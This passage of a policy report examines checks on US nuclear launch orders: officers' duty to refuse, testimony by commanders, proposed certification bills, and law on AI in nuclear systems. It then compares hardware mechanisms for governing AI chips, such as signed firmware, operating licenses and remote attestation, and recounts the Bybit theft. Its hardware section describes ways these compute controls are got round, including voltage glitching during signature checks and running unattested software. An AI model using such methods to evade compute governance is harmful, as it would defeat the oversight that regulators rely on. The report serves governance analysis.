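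The lawyer Ashley Nicolas, who studied launch authority with Mary DeRosa of Georgetown University, reached the same conclusion. *NTI Seminar*, Miller's account of a 2019 event at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that launch crews verify only that an order came from the president, and are unlikely to have the time, information, qualifications or authority to assess whether it is legal.

More time wouldn't help a crew much in judging a launch order. Bomber crews have hours to think on the way to a target, but they can't deduce what the president knew or what the enemy was about to do. Somebody would have to send them an account of the crisis along with the order, and they would then have to decide whether to believe it.

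### The duty to refuse

American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. According to Knight-Boyle, disobeying a lawful order can be punished by up to five years of confinement in peacetime and by death in wartime. An officer who refuses an order therefore risks these penalties if a court later decides that the order was lawful.

The duty to refuse also has a high threshold. DeRosa and Nicolas say it applies to orders that are "manifestly" or "patently" unlawful, which they think would be hard to determine in a crisis. Shulkitas's *The Discipline of Refusal* (2026) traces the standard to the case of William Calley, an Army lieutenant convicted for his part in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Following orders is no defense if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that the order was unlawful. Officers learn to refuse, for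 example, orders to fire on noncombatants or to give no quarter.

This standard suits a soldier ordered to shoot unarmed villagers, because the soldier can see what makes the order illegal without having to forecast anything. A launch officer sees only a plan number. The commander of Strategic Command knows the targets, but whether a strike is proportionate depends on estimates of deaths on both sides, and sensible people can usually disagree about those. A rule that requires officers to refuse only obviously illegal orders will therefore not stop most doubtful nuclear orders.

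Senator Todd Young asked the 2017 witnesses what legal standard an officer should apply, and whether the officer would have to conclude that no reasonable person could find the strike necessary or proportionate. McKeon knew of no strict standard of that kind and noted that courts seldom get to decide such cases. Kehler could not describe the standard on the spot. Both men expected experienced commanders and their legal advisers to work it out together. That may well be the best available method, but it leaves the people who judge an order's content without a precise standard to apply.

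There is also little evidence of how officers behave when the duty conflicts with an order from the top. Senator Cory Booker asked Kehler in writing for cases from the previous 50 years in which American officers had refused an unlawful order. Kehler answered that he wasn't personally aware of any case in which officers had been intentionally given one, although the My Lai massacre of 1968 falls within that period. He did know of many cases in which people had raised and resolved legal problems before an order was issued. McKeon recalled a commander who saw a questionable, non-nuclear order coming and began asking Pentagon lawyers about it months in advance. These examples are evidence that officers speak up early, but much weaker evidence that a general would refuse a president who phoned with an order at night.

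### What the commanders said they would do

Senator Ben Cardin asked Kehler whether he could disobey a president who ordered a disproportionate nuclear first strike. Kehler said yes. If the president had skipped the usual consultations, Kehler said, he would not have treated the order as illegal for that reason alone. He would have told the president, "I am not ready to proceed," while he determined whether the order was legal.

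Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then. Kehler said he did not know exactly. Later in the hearing, McKeon said the president would probably tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to carry out the strike, and if the commander still refused, the president would need a new secretary or a new commander. McKeon called this a constitutional crisis. The refusal would also delay the strike but not veto it, since the president could keep replacing people until someone agreed.

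Four days after the hearing, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, similarly said he would push back against an illegal launch order and offer the president alternatives (Insinna, 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). The Congressional Research Service expects legal questions to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Nobody has to disobey if the commander can persuade the president to replace an unlawful order with a lawful one, but this requires a president who is willing to listen.

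Kehler gave Knight-Boyle a fuller account in 2025. If a president called without warning to ask for a nuclear strike, Kehler said, he would first talk to his own operations center to find out what was happening and why the president was asking. He would then want to know whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If not, there would be no "entering argument", meaning no reason to be discussing nuclear weapons. In that case, he said, whoever received the call should ask for more information instead of simply saying no.

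These questions are about content, and Kehler's first two are short enough to ask in a hurry. They come from published US policy on when the country would consider using nuclear weapons, and he uses them as a first filter for the legal tests of necessity, distinction and proportionality. The filter works best in the most unusual case, when a president wants a nuclear strike and there is no crisis. In a war with a nuclear-armed country, the answer to both questions could easily be yes before the president had said anything about the target.

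Asking for more information also works better against a hasty president than a determined one. Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, treats a "precipitous president" and a "rogue president" as separate dangers. An hour of questions may lead a president acting in haste to reconsider, but one who is determined to strike can answer the questions, or stop taking them and call someone else.

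### Why a refusal might fail

Two senior officials who feared a bad nuclear order tried to add a check on its content by inserting themselves into the process. In 1974, with Richard Nixon drinking heavily and close to resigning, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley told officers involved in nuclear command to call him if such an order came.

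Neither instruction had legal force. Knight-Boyle writes that subordinates would not have had to follow them, and that Schlesinger or Milley might have been unable to stop a launch even after hearing of it. Milley's instruction was easier to justify because he was partly asking officers to follow the normal procedure, in which the chairman is supposed to join the decision conference. Blair thinks Schlesinger's intervention may have been prudent, but calls it an unreliable stopgap that set a bad precedent. Officials could use the same kind of intervention to quietly block a sensible president.

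Blair did not find the assurances Kehler and Hyten gave in 2017 very convincing either. The most practical problem he raises is that the war room normally sends a launch order straight to the crews, and Strategic Command receives it at the same time. Its commander could try to cancel the order, but the message would almost certainly arrive too late. So the commander can judge the order only if they are in the conference before the war room transmits it, or if Strategic Command has taken over the war room's job, which is less usual.

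Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service give Strategic Command a larger part in carrying out the order than Blair does. The law describes a chain of command from the president through the secretary of defense to the commander, but, as Blair points out, it applies "unless otherwise directed by the President". If Blair is right about the normal route, the last person able to stop an unlawful order may be the officer on duty in the war room, who is usually a colonel. McKeon reassured senators that four-star generals "are not shrinking violets", but a colonel on the line with the president is in a weaker position than a general.

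Blair also objects that the generals' promise to refuse an illegal order does not cover an order that is legal but terrible. They also said little about what they would consider illegal. In 2017 the pressing example was a preventive strike to keep North Korea from acquiring missiles that could reach the United States, and neither general said whether that would be lawful. Blair adds that military training strongly instills obedience to civilians, so refusal is a weak safeguard. He thinks that if officers did refuse reliably, civilian control could suffer.

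Feaver expected the system to carry out a president's order during an attack. An order out of nowhere worried him less, because the president would need many people to cooperate, and their questions would slow things down. According to his testimony, the outcome also depends on what he calls "wetware", the people in the system and the relations between them, which nobody can inspect the way engineers inspect a lock. Senator Ed Markey doubted that those people would resist at all, since the president had hired most of them.

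Knight-Boyle thinks it very unlikely that a president could get an illegal strike carried out on a random day, and worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, told her there is little protection against that. War widens the president's authority, makes it easier to argue that a strike is proportionate, and gives officers less time to object. The officers who must accept the argument are trained in the law of armed conflict but are not lawyers, and any court would rule only after the strike. Lawyers review strike plans in advance, and several bills would require officials to certify certain orders, but neither gives the crews more information.

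### Whether officers should be a check at all

In 2026 American military writers debated how far officers should restrain a president, on nuclear or other matters. In *Who Checks the President?*, Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) say that checking contentious policies is the job of elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military. In *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation.

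An officer could accept both positions by leaving policy to politicians and objecting only on legal grounds, but people disagree about which orders are illegal. Senator Marco Rubio warned in 2017 against "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disliked. Civilian control would mean little if every officer could turn a policy disagreement into a legal one. But if officers accept the White House's view of the law, the duty to refuse unlawful orders would have little effect, because a president who gives one will rarely call it unlawful. Kehler told Cardin that a commander would have to make an independent judgment even if the White House called the order legal.

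Shulkitas proposes that officers object in writing, without refusing, when a lawful order seems to threaten the constitutional system. The officer would give the objection to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct. The commander would still decide whether to carry out the order. This could work well for a long deployment or a series of personnel decisions, where Congress or an inspector general has time to notice a pattern. It would be nearly useless for a missile launch, because nobody can recall the missiles afterward. An officer could still use the procedure before a launch order, to object to a strike plan or to the way a president was running a crisis.

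The view that Congress and the public should do the checking has the same problem. They can change the law, refuse to authorize a war, or vote a president out, but they cannot examine a particular order in the minutes between the decision and the launch. During those minutes, only the president's advisers and the officers on the line can object, whether or not they should have that job.

### Positive human action

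In December 2024 Congress adopted a statement of policy on artificial intelligence in nuclear systems, so federal law now addresses the human role in a launch. Under the policy, as reproduced from the US Code on the website CustomsMobile, the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of three nuclear safeguards: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In a text hosted by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the policy comes after a call for particular care that AI not increase the risk of someone compromising critical strategic assets.

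The provision does not say what the human must verify. A launch officer who compares two codes and turns a key has taken a positive human action, even without knowing where the missile is going. The provision also covers only how people carry out a decision the president has already made. "Validation of communications" is an authority check, and nothing in the provision requires anyone to ask whether the strike is lawful or to have the information needed to answer.

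A 2026 bill would go further. It would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, because some command decisions are too consequential for machines, according to the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office. The ban would establish more firmly that a person must act, but it wouldn't by itself give that person anything to check.

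Feaver gave a good reason to keep people involved at the 2017 hearing. The United States could have automated its launch system decades ago, but every generation of leaders thought this would be foolish. In past false alarms, people examined the warning and concluded it was false. But they had sensor data and some time to doubt it. A launch officer has only the message and the card in the safe, so requiring a human to turn the key does not recreate the conditions in which human judgment has worked before.

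## Legal review in advance and proposals to certify launch orders

A launch crew has almost no information for judging an order, so someone who knows more has to judge it earlier. Government lawyers already do part of this when they review the strike plans a president can choose from, often long before a crisis. Several reformers also want a senior official to certify that an order is legal after the president gives it and before anyone carries it out.

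### How a strike option reaches the president

Each new president either keeps the previous president's guidance on using nuclear weapons or issues new guidance. In an interview with Knight-Boyle, Kehler sums up the guidance as the president saying, "If deterrence fails, I want you to do the following things." The defense secretary turns the guidance into more detailed instructions, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turns those into directions for the commanders who write the plans. Planners choose targets that serve the president's objectives, then match each target with a weapon, considering the weapon's yield, range and accuracy and the target's size and vulnerability.

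Lawyers work with the planners throughout to make sure every option complies with the law of armed conflict. The finished options go into the "black book" that a military aide carries in the football. The book was once a heavy set of war plans. Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision, so it became a simple list, which one former military aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu."

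Planners at Strategic Command keep the options up to date. They take Russian missile silos off the target list if Russia dismantles them under an arms control agreement, and they may add new silos that Russia builds. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quotes Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon under secretary, as testifying that the department is increasing the nuclear options available to the president.

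If none of the existing options fits, Strategic Command can draw up a new one during the crisis, which it calls adaptive planning. Kehler used to have his staff practice on scenarios that the planning guidance did not cover, because he thought the attacks of September 11, 2001 had shown a failure of imagination. Lawyers and planners at Strategic Command, the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff still do a legal review of a new option, but they do it faster and finish before the president sees the option. Planners can prepare a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives would take too long, partly because of the legal review.

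### Approval for an assumed crisis

When lawyers review the black book, they approve plans for circumstances that have not happened yet. In the notation used earlier, they work out content(*a*, *s*₀, *φ*), where *a* is the strike, *s*₀ is the situation the plan assumes and *φ* is the law. When the president gives the order, the relevant result is content(*a*, *s*, *φ*), where *s* is the situation on that day. The lawyers' answer still holds only if *s* matches *s*₀ in every legally relevant respect.

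Lawyers could approve Greg Weaver's example of a proportionate strike, which kills 7 million Russian civilians to save far more Americans, for use when Russia is about to attack. If a president ordered the same option from the book when Russia had no plan to attack, the missiles would hit the same targets and kill as many civilians, but save nobody.

Some legal findings last longer than others. Whether a target is military depends mostly on the target itself, so a finding that a missile silo is military will probably still hold next year. Necessity and proportionality depend on what the enemy is doing and what else could stop it, which planners cannot know before the crisis begins. The lawfulness of a reprisal, an otherwise illegal attack made in answer to an enemy's illegal attack, depends even more on events. Brad Clark, a retired military lawyer who worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon,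 has written that it "may be in the eye of the beholder," as Knight-Boyle reports.

Lawyers who review an option during a crisis know which war they are in and roughly what the president hopes to achieve, so the situation they assume is much closer to the real one. But they have less time than lawyers who review options in advance. Kehler says Strategic Command has worked for decades to make adaptive planning faster. That helps with the "always" goal, but it probably leaves the lawyers even less time to find a problem.

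Both kinds of review also need lawyers who feel free to object. Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department* describes how the Trump administration replaced the military's top lawyers through a process that reduced the role of military lawyers and gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth more power. The new heads of the Army's and Air Force's legal corps came from the reserves, which broke with tradition. These changes give outsiders less reason to rely on an approval they cannot see, but are not evidence that anyone has approved an unlawful nuclear option.

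Even a perfect legal review would not tell a president whether to use the option.

### Betts and Waxman's two certificates

Five days after the Senate hearing of November 2017, two Columbia University professors proposed in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) that the United States should not use nuclear weapons first until two officials had certified the order. The defense secretary would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it definitely came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Each could appoint a designee. The requirement would not apply if the country was under enemy attack.

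Betts and Waxman wanted to make officers more likely to obey a good order and less likely to obey a bad one. Without certificates, officers might refuse even a justified order because they doubted it was real or thought it immoral. Certificates would give officers a reason to trust a certified order and a legal basis for refusing an uncertified one. The second and third officials would also make it harder for a hacker or an unhinged aide to send a false order.

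The defense secretary's certificate is purely an authority check. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (Whitlark 2019) describes the plan as "additional authentication of a presidential order," which fits the secretary's half of it well.

The attorney general's certificate is harder to classify. Betts and Waxman returned to the idea in *The President and the Bomb* (2018), where "legal" means "within the president's authority and proper legal bounds." The first part concerns whether the president may order the strike without Congress. The second presumably includes the law of armed conflict, and so covers the content of the strike. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair described only a content check, in which the attorney general would certify that the strike was proportional, that it was not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would be sufficient. That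 check would require casualty estimates and a list of alternatives, whereas an attorney general who considered only the president's authority could sign without knowing the target.

Betts and Waxman see this flexibility as an advantage, because Congress would not have to settle when a president may decide alone to use nuclear weapons. That might make the plan easier to pass. But the attorney general would have no written standard to apply. Kehler and McKeon ran into the same difficulty when Senator Young asked them about an officer's duty to refuse.

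### The Peters and Markey-Lieu bills

Representative Scott Peters and two colleagues introduced a version of the idea on May 21, 2025, as *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, according to the official record of H.R. 3564. The bill would bar spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless the president decides that the strike is in the country's best interests and the defense secretary certifies that the decision is "valid and legal." The secretary would therefore make both of the findings that Betts and Waxman split between two departments. The bill gives the attorney general no role and does not define "valid" or "legal."

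The secretary would have to send the certificate to five leaders of Congress no more than seven days before the strike. This limit keeps the certificate fairly recent, though much can change in a week of crisis. There is no minimum notice, so the secretary could send it a minute before the launch. The leaders would have no vote.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a different approach in several Congresses. Their *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* would prohibit a first-use strike unless Congress has declared a war and expressly authorized the strike. The bill adds Congress as a second authority alongside the president, but it includes no test of the target, the likely deaths or the alternatives. A strike that Congress had authorized would therefore satisfy the bill even if it broke the law of armed conflict. Congress could attach conditions about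 targets when it voted, but the bill does not require it to.

Blair called the Markey-Lieu approach a good step, but worried that in a war lasting years, a president might turn to nuclear weapons long after the vote. The requirement for express authorization partly closes this gap, unless Congress words the authorization broadly. The Peters bill leaves a larger gap because it exempts every declared war from certification. Congress last declared war in 1942, so this exemption has mattered little in practice.

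*Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Jonas and McWhorter, 2023) proposes a third plan, which would require both the vice president and the defense secretary to approve any first use. This keeps the decision inside the executive branch and requires no legal finding.

| Plan | Who must act | What they do | When the requirement does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general | Certify that the order came from the president and is legal | Enemy attack |
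| Peters bill | Defense secretary | Certifies that the president's decision is valid and legal | Declared war, nuclear attack, or warning of an incoming missile |
| Markey-Lieu bill | Congress | Declares war and expressly authorizes the strike | After officials confirm a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally |
| Jonas and McWhorter | Vice president and defense secretary | Approve the strike | Nuclear attack, or another attack that threatens the nation's survival |

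None of this is law. The Peters bill was still in committee in late 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview*. Both versions of the Markey-Lieu bill were too, according to PolicySoup's *S. 192 (119th) Bill Overview* and WTFVote's page on the House version. All three will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Similar efforts have failed. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, reports that a 1972 amendment to require congressional approval for first use lost 68 to 10, and that an earlier Markey-Lieu bill had 81 cosponsors in the House, only one of them a Republican.

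The war with Iran that began in February 2026 renewed interest in the subject. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president had many of the psychological traits that could lead to an unwise use of nuclear weapons. By November, more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, as Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*.

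### Delay and the exception for an attack

Knight-Boyle worries that a dispute over certification could delay a launch, weaken deterrence and confuse the chain of command. Betts and Waxman reply that their requirement would not apply under enemy attack, when delay would matter most. Peters (2026), in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, likewise says his bill would not weaken the country's ability to defend itself.

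This is a good answer for retaliation but a less complete one for a conventional war. The United States has always kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to deter attacks on its allies, and an enemy might gamble that the attorney general would refuse to sign. Singh thinks the danger of deadlock or open dissent matters more than the lost time. But officers might be more willing to carry out a first-use order that two cabinet members had certified, which would make the threat more credible. There is no good evidence on which effect would be larger.

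*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, credits the existing system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is a reason to be careful with the procedures for retaliation. But no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so the record is much weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unlawful order to strike first.

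Someone has to decide when the exception applies. Betts and Waxman do not say who, or whether "enemy attack" includes a conventional one. The Peters bill is more specific, but its exception for a "launch-on-warning scenario" is very broad. It applies when early warning systems have detected a missile heading for the territory of the United States or a listed ally. The bill does not require the missile to be nuclear or the president to strike the country that fired it. Under a literal reading, a single conventional missile heading for Poland would remove the certification requirement for a nuclear strike on any country while the scenario lasted. The bill also does not specify who decides whether the warning is real, so a false alarm could have the same effect.

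Congress could limit the exception to nuclear missiles, but this limit would be hard to apply. Knight-Boyle points out that some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and early warning systems cannot detect which kind is on board.

The Markey-Lieu bill has a narrower exception. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must first confirm to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. This is a small content check, because they would be confirming a fact about the world. Requiring an actual explosion makes the exception much harder to trigger by mistake than if a warning were enough. But missiles in flight have not struck anything yet, so the bill would probably prevent a president from launching on warning, and waiting for an explosion may be too late to save the land-based missiles. People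 who already think the United States should give up launching on warning will find this tradeoff easy to accept.

### The president's constitutional powers

Some opponents doubt that Congress can impose these limits. Singh notes that the earlier Articles of Confederation let Congress make rules for the armed forces and direct their operations, but the Constitution kept only the first of these powers. This suggests that directing operations belongs to the president, and choosing a weapon during a war looks like part of that. Singh also describes the view of other scholars, who think the president's power of command applies only where Congress has given no specific direction. A 2017 Congressional Research Service memorandum, which Singh quotes, found "no clear answer."

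Betts and Waxman anticipated this objection and reply that certification would help ensure that the armed forces properly carry out the president's commands. This reply works for the defense secretary's certificate, because confirming where an order came from doesn't reduce the president's authority. It works less well for the attorney general's certificate, which is meant to stop some orders that the president did give.

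The Markey-Lieu bill instead treats a nuclear first strike as a major act of war and relies on Congress's power to declare war. This argument is strongest in peacetime. Knight-Boyle notes that if the country is already at war, the bill would restrict how the commander in chief fights it, which raises a more serious constitutional problem.

A president who defied such a law would be in a weak legal position. Jonas and McWhorter explain that, under a framework the courts have used since 1952, presidential power is at its lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress. This weakness would matter only after the launch, and only if a court took the case.

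Some votes in Congress have little effect. In June 2026 both houses voted to order American troops out of the war with Iran, by 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate, but the war continued. According to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026), the resolution did not have the force of law. A July letter to Congress from a coalition of advocacy groups (Demand Progress, 2026) disagreed and accused the administration of failing to comply with the law. Either of the nuclear bills would clearly be binding if enacted, because it would be an ordinary statute, but the president could veto it, and supporters would then need two-thirds of both houses.

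Trachtenberg (2021), in *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, argues that the Constitution already has a remedy in the 25th Amendment, which provides for transferring power to the vice president when a president cannot do the job. But this is another authority check, because it changes who may give orders. It does not address an illegal order from a president who is fit for office. It would also be slow, since the vice president and a majority of the cabinet would normally have to act together.

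### Officials who can refuse, and presidents who can fire them

Knight-Boyle also objects that certification would in practice give unelected officials a veto over an elected president. Defenders could answer that the certifier may refuse only on legal grounds, but this keeps the veto narrow only if the legal standard is clear, and neither Betts and Waxman nor Peters provides a clear one. A better answer is that military officers, who are also unelected and are further from the voters than a cabinet member is, already have the job of refusing illegal orders. Singh favors requiring agreement within the executive branch partly because the military would then not have to judge whether a launch order is legal.

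Jonas and McWhorter would include the vice president, who is elected and would take over the nuclear codes if the president died. They would leave out the attorney general, who is not involved enough in daily military matters, and rely on advice from the Defense Department's lawyers. They also reject proposals to include congressional leaders, because of leaks and gridlock, or Supreme Court justices, who are used to taking months to decide cases. Their plan weakens the democratic objection, but it relies on the vice president and the defense secretary to approve the strike, and they could do so for any reason, including loyalty.

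Loyalty matters because the president can dismiss most of the proposed certifiers. War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?* describes the president's power to force out cabinet members and military officers as "unquestioned." The president could therefore replace a reluctant certifier, just as McKeon said of a reluctant commander.

Designees could make it easier to reach the certifiers in time. Suppose a president has a 90 percent chance of reaching each of Betts and Waxman's two certifiers in time, and all absences are independent. Both would then be available 81 percent of the time. If each had one designee who was equally easy to reach, the president could reach someone for both certificates about 98 percent of the time. But suppose each of these people also has a 20 percent chance of certifying an illegal order. If the president could turn to the attorney general's designee after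 the attorney general refused, the chance of getting that certificate would rise from 20 to 36 percent. A law could prevent this by letting designees act only when the official is unreachable, though someone would also have to verify that the official was unreachable.

The vice president is the only executive branch official on these lists whom the president cannot fire. This may be a stronger argument for Jonas and McWhorter's plan than the one they give, which is based on the line of succession.

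Firing a cabinet member also takes time and attracts attention, which might stop a president acting in haste. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* argues that the most effective restraints on an irrational president are informal and mostly exist already, since the armed forces would probably resist a sudden peacetime order whatever the law said. If that is right, certification would mainly help people who already wanted to refuse. Betts and Waxman would count this as a success, because they think a system that depends on disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable.

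### What a signature proves

Whether a certificate is a content check depends on a person's place in the chain of command. An attorney general who studied the target, the likely deaths and the alternatives before signing would have checked the content of the order. The officer in the war room who received the certificate would be making another authority check. That officer could confirm that the attorney general had signed, but not what the attorney general had reviewed, because the certificate would be the same if the attorney general had read nothing.

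The plans differ in whether they would distinguish an order to strike a remote missile base from an otherwise identical order to strike a city with no military target. The defense secretary's certificate of validity would be the same for both, because both came from the president. A declaration of war that authorized nuclear strikes in general would also cover both. A certificate of legality should be available only for the strike on the base. But neither Betts and Waxman's article nor the Peters bill requires the certifier to give reasons, so others would find it hard to know whether the target had affected the decision.

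A certificate also has to reach someone who can stop the launch. Under the Peters bill it goes to leaders of Congress, and the bill does not require the war room to wait for it or include it in the launch message. To notice that a certificate was missing, an officer there would have to know about the law and ask whether the secretary had signed. Bellovin's advice about locks, to find the one path that every use must take and block it, also applies here. Jonas and McWhorter describe another proposal that follows this advice more closely, in which the war room could not carry out the president's order until the vice president and the Speaker of the House had agreed.

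Certification would be more practical if it built on the advance legal review, in which lawyers have already studied the targets of each option in the black book. If each option came with a written list of the conditions the lawyers had assumed, such as an enemy about to launch and no other way to stop it, the attorney general could check whether those conditions held that day and record the answers. This would still require good intelligence and an honest official. But a few specific questions are easier to answer in ten minutes than the general question of whether a nuclear strike is legal, and investigators could later compare the answers with what the attorney general knew.

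## AI hardware that checks signatures and AI hardware that checks rules

Today's AI chips can check that their manufacturer signed the software they are about to run, but they cannot check what anyone will use that software for. A signature on a launch certificate has the same limit. Chips that would also check the computation itself exist mostly as designs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI through hardware, from currently deployable to speculative. The table covers the main mechanisms that check something before or while a chip runs. Chips called GPUs do most AI computing, and Nvidia's H100 is a widely used GPU.

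| Mechanism | What goes in | What is compared | What a pass allows | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Low-level code and a signature | The signature with the manufacturer's key | The chip starts | On sale, including on the H100 |
| Operating license | A signed permission for one chip | The signature and chip number with stored values | A set amount of computing | Detailed designs |
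| Remote attestation | A signed report on the chip's software | The report with the software an outsider expects | Whatever the outsider decides | On sale, with limits on scale |
| Guarantee processor | Data and instructions going to and from the chip | The activity with a ruleset | Activity that follows the rules | An early prototype that measures power use |
| Provable contract for a GPU | A program and a proof about it | The proof with a specification | The program runs | Proposal |
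| Compute limit | A count of operations | The count with a ceiling | Work below the ceiling | Counters exist, but secure metering needs research |
| Cluster limit | A list of chips to be connected | The list with an approved group or maximum size | Fast links inside the group | Speculative when built into chips |
| Location limit | The chip's reply to a timed signal | The delay with a maximum | Normal operation | Software version feasible soon |

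### Signed firmware

Firmware is the low-level code that operates a device. In secure boot, the manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before starting. Rollback protection adds a minimum version number, held in memory that can only count upward, so an owner cannot reinstall an old version that lacks some restriction. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, quotes Nvidia's description of the H100, which includes both features.

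This is the authority check from the start of the report, with the firmware as the message *m* and the manufacturer's public key as *k*. It does not test whether the firmware is good. Petrie points out that if the manufacturer signs a version with a security hole, a chip that never receives a later update will accept that version indefinitely. If an employee adds a back door before the code is signed, every chip will accept the code.

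Someone with physical access to the chip can also disrupt the signature check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then disrupts the chip's voltage while it checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check can then pass when it should fail. Repeating the check several times makes the attack harder.

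### Operating licenses

Secure boot controls which code a chip runs, while an operating license would control whether the chip can keep running. In Petrie's design, each license is a small file containing the chip's number, a serial number for the license, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file. The chip checks the signature, that the license is for this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then counts down the allowance as it works and stops at zero unless it has another valid license.

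Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. Ansari describes a gentler design from the RAND Corporation that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licenses to temporary passwords. Licenses also closely resemble permissive action links. The main difference is that a license expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that licenses have to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a "stop" signal, but cannot forge the signature on a new license. A government that wanted to halt AI development would therefore stop issuing licenses, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025)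 calls a pause button. The pause would take effect slowly if owners had saved up unused licenses, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for evidence that a chip has used its old ones.

Designers can put the lock in thousands of places on a chip, an advantage they don't have with a bomb. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for a current license and controls some essential function. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks to get a working chip.

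None of this gives the chip any information about the work. Petrie chose to count clock cycles partly because the aim was only to switch chips on or off, which doesn't require distinguishing kinds of work. A hospital modeling proteins and a criminal group training a hacking model could hold identical licenses. The regulator can ask applicants what they intend to do and may investigate their answers, but that is a content check done by a person. The chip cannot detect whether the owner later changes plans.

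Regulators could tie the permission more closely to the work by signing each job separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this would take two to five years to develop, and warns that the people approving jobs might need substantial access to a developer's algorithms. Signing each job would resemble lawyers approving a particular strike option for the black book. The approval would cover a specific action, but the machine carrying it out would still compare signatures.

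### Reporting which software is running

Remote attestation helps someone far away check what software a chip is running. The chip signs a report that identifies the software, using a secret key placed in the chip at the factory, and the other party compares the report with what it expected. On the H100, remote attestation is part of confidential computing, a feature that protects a customer's data from the data center's owner.

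The report identifies the software but does not show how it will behave. That may be enough for a short program that experts have studied. It is much less useful for a large AI model, because a digital fingerprint can show exactly which model is loaded but not whether it will help a stranger break into a bank.

Attestation also only reports on software and does not prevent forbidden work. Petrie and Aarne note that a developer can leave the attested software unchanged and do that work with different software. An inspector could catch this by demanding a complete account of every chip's time. The largest training runs use thousands of chips, but in April 2025 Nvidia's attestation did not yet work across multiple servers. Nvidia also did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

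Computer scientists distinguished between checking a program's identity and checking its behavior long before anyone proposed such checks for AI. In 2004, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed property-based attestation, in which a computer would prove that it had some required property without revealing its exact configuration. Somebody still had to establish which configurations had the property. If a trusted third party did so and issued certificates, the remote user was again checking a signature. The same year, Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz proposed semantic remote attestation, in which a trusted layer of software would observe and report how a program behaved. Neither approach replaced attestation by identity, and the H100's reports still rest on signed firmware and a record of what the machine loaded.

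### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves used valid signatures to steal about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit was making a routine transfer of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from a "cold" wallet kept offline for safety to a "hot" wallet for everyday use. At least three authorized people had to sign before money could leave the cold wallet.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstructed the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet, and altered the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The page worked normally for other customers. When Bybit's signers opened it, they apparently saw the transfer they were expecting, but the page sent them a different transaction to sign. That transaction replaced the program controlling the wallet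 with one belonging to the attackers.

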